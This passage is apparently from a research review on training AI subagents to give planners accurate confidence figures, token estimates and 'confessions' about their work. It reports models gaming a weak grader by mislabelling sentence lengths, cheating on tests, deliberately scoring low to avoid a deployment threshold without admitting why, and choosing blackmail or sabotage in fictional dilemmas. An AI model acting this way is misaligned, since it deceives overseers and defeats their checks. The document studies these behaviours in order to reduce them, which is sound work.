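| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. The error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when it tried the same question more than once.

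Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt. Asking the model trained only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis, and skipping it cut the model's token use by more than half.

A planner that can't train its subagents could train a separate model to judge their answers. After training on mathematics, Damani and colleagues' separate judge had a discrimination score of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the model trained to judge itself. On unfamiliar subjects, the judge did worse than the model, scoring 0.55 to its 0.60. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

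### Agents that search and act

These models answered questions without using tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that training with tools can raise or lower a model's confidence. On general knowledge questions that a small Qwen model got wrong both with and without tools, its average confidence in its answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training with a search engine. On mathematics problems it got wrong both ways, average confidence fell from 97% without tools to 89% after training with a tool for running code.

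They suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. By that reasoning, subagent A should be easier to calibrate than C, because A's conversion script may crash, while C will find plenty of code to read whether or not that code contains a flaw.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with several rewards. The table shows the small model's results on one set of general-knowledge questions.

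| Reward | Right answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Full Brier penalty | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| One-third Brier penalty | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Margin for right answers | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A developer who looked only at calibration and discrimination would choose the full Brier penalty, even though it halved the number of right answers. With the same reward, a larger model became more accurate on these questions, but its accuracy on another set fell from 40.7% to 24.4%.

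In theory the full penalty never rewards failure more than trying, because p² can't be negative. But trying gains very little on a hard question. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, compared with 0.1 under the ordinary reward, and a gain that small may easily get lost in the randomness of training. A wrong answer with zero confidence always earns 0, so it is a safe habit to learn.

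The margin reward restores the gain from trying. With a weight b, the model earns

- 1 + b × (1 − (1 − q)²) if it is right
- −b × q² if it is wrong

The average reward for an honest answer is p + b × p², so even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns more than 0.1. Xuan and colleagues allow different weights on the two lines, but honest confidence earns the most only if the weights are equal. If the first weight were twice the second, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most by stating 67%. The margin reward kept accuracy high but left a calibration error of 0.30, so a planner would still have to correct the agent's confidence figures.

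An agent on a long task has to predict whether the whole run will succeed, not just whether its current step is right. Hathidara trained an agent to do this by having it state a probability of final success at every step, then scoring these predictions with the Brier score after the run ended. The main test was a text-based game of household tasks, with six attempts at each task during training.

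Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that most runs fail. Its average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. A correction formula could have made the same adjustment without training.

The improvement in discrimination was smaller but more useful. Training raised discrimination over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Training only for the correct answer format raised it to 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%. Discrimination between good and bad attempts at the same task remained weak, though it improved in the first few steps of a second text game.

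Hathidara also trained agents on recordings of finished runs from a simulated shop, using six different formulas to score confidence. All six worked about equally well, including the logarithmic score, which can encourage deliberate failure in other settings. This is probably because the outcomes were already fixed, so the model couldn't improve its calibration by failing. Developers worried about confidence reward hacking could train confidence on recordings and reward the work separately.

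### Confessions

Work reports contain claims about what the subagent did, such as which tests it ran. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to make such claims truthfully. After the model gives its main answer, it receives a request for a second report, called a confession. In it, the model lists every explicit and implied instruction, assesses whether its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

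A separate grading model scores the confession on how complete its list is, how accurate its assessment is and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and earns another for the admission. If the model lost the first reward by admitting a shortcut, the training would teach it to keep quiet.

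The model might still learn to deceive the confession grader, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating earns more reward than trying to solve it. A confession that hides the cheating might also fool its grader 50% of the time. But the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the relevant lines of code, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching for every possible fault. An honest confession earns more reward than a false one if the grader accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time.

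OpenAI tested this argument by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with a deliberately weak grader, which scored both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the grader became worse at spotting failed answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

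In a range of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not admit it in 4.4% of all cases on average. A planner needs to know the share of violations that go unreported, which also depends on how often the model broke its instructions. If it did so in half of the cases, it failed to admit 8.8% of its violations, but if it did so in only a tenth, it failed to admit 44%.

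Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because most of the confessions were already accurate. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was more likely to state plainly that it had failed an instruction, while the untrained model was more often unsure. Some of the benefit may come from asking alone, since Ghosh's agents disclosed their shortcuts on request without this training.

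Nearly all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore a good way to find shortcuts that a subagent knows about, but not honest errors, such as C misreading a function and believing it is safe.

In one test, the model had a reason to do badly on purpose because its instructions stated that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. On this test, its confessions appeared to get worse with training. When the researchers read them, they found that the model usually admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the threshold. A planner could still reject the wrong answers, but it would not learn that they were deliberate.

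Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly only about things the developers thought to ask about. So a planner should add questions that suit the job. It could ask C which files it didn't open, and ask A whether it changed the script after the last test.

The planner can send work back after a confession, but the developer has to keep that decision from affecting the subagent's rewards. The developer also shouldn't drop the versions of a subagent that confess most often, because that would leave only those that confess less.

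### Graders and narrow lessons

A grader that sees only the report can't distinguish a thorough search from a well-written claim of one, so it may reward confident wording. Giving the grader the transcript helps, but it can still misjudge what a good report looks like.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, while training older Claude models to behave well in fictional dilemmas where the models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Using the grader from Anthropic's ordinary training to select the examples worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think that this grader, like the model, was poor at recognising the right behaviour in such situations.

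Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. An equivalent example for reports would show a subagent listing the files it didn't open and explaining that the planner needs the list to decide whether to order another search.

A subagent may also learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in their test improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits. Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice improved the test score by as much with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour.

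They also found that nearly all of the earlier safety training had used ordinary chats without tools. Adding tool descriptions to these chats substantially reduced misbehaviour in agents, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Training honest reporting only in chat could easily leave the same gap, so developers should also include tool output, long transcripts and requests from other agents.

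A model can learn different things from this kind of training depending on which documents it read beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical alignment training but adopted different values, because they had first trained on documents describing different intended behaviour. Documents about why planners need accurate reports might help a subagent apply its training to new kinds of report. This is a guess, since the experiments concerned values and ethical choices, not work reports.

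In OpenAI's tests, the honesty learned from training on confessions carried over to situations unlike those in training. But all the confessions followed the same kind of request, and the model sometimes confessed to things it had hidden in its main answer. Training on confessions may therefore not make a subagent's ordinary summaries more honest, so a planner should keep asking for confessions.

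### A training loop

Suppose a developer wants to train A, B and C for work like the billing project. The developer first collects several attempts at each of a few hundred jobs, with generous token limits. It pauses each run at random points and asks a copy of the subagent for a token estimate and a confidence level. The working copy never sees these figures, so it can't use up tokens to match the estimate. When the run ends, the subagent writes its normal report and then answers a separate request for a confession.

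| Report | Source of the right answer | Reward | Test to hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token estimate | Provider's count for the rest of the run | Percentile penalty | A kind of job absent from training |
| Stated confidence | Tests that the subagent can't see | Brier penalty, with a margin for success | Several attempts at each of a set of new tasks |
| Confession | Transcript, files and tool output | Accuracy and completeness of the confession | Jobs with planted flaws, and requests in a new format |

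The developer first trains the subagent on supervised examples made from these records, so that it learns the format and has a reasonable chance of earning rewards. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, applying the confession reward only to the confession's text.

A simple program can check some claims in a confession, such as which files the subagent opened or whether it ran a test after its last change. These checks should take priority because the confession's wording can't affect their results. For the remaining claims, the developer needs a grader that reads the transcript, perhaps one built like FaithDetector. The grader should penalise false admissions as well as omissions. Otherwise a subagent could earn a high score by confessing to everything, and the planner would waste tokens repeating good work.

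Training a subagent to state its confidence accurately takes many runs. Suppose B attempts the crash fix eight times, states 50% each time and succeeds three times. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, it earns an average of 0.125 points per attempt, compared with 0.141 if it had stated 37.5%. The difference is so small that B learns very little from a single job. Repeated attempts at the same job still justify the tokens they use because they let the developer measure whether B can tell its good fixes from its bad ones.

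During training, the developer should have a stronger grader or a person rescore a random sample of confessions. If the training grader's scores rise while the second scores stay flat or fall, the subagent is probably learning to exploit the training grader.

The developer must never train on the held-out tests because, as Kutasov and colleagues point out, training on a test can hide a problem without removing it. In one of these tests, the developer should request the same estimate both when the subagent would benefit from giving a high figure and when it wouldn't, to see whether it still exaggerates after training. The developer should also repeat the tests after every upgrade, because a subagent that has become better at fixing crashes but still states its old confidence will be underconfident.

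A company that rents its subagents usually can't run this loop, but it can use parts of it. It can forecast token use from its own logs, train a small judge on past results and ask for a confession at the end of every job. Asking requires no training, so the company can start there and check a sample of the confessions against the transcripts.
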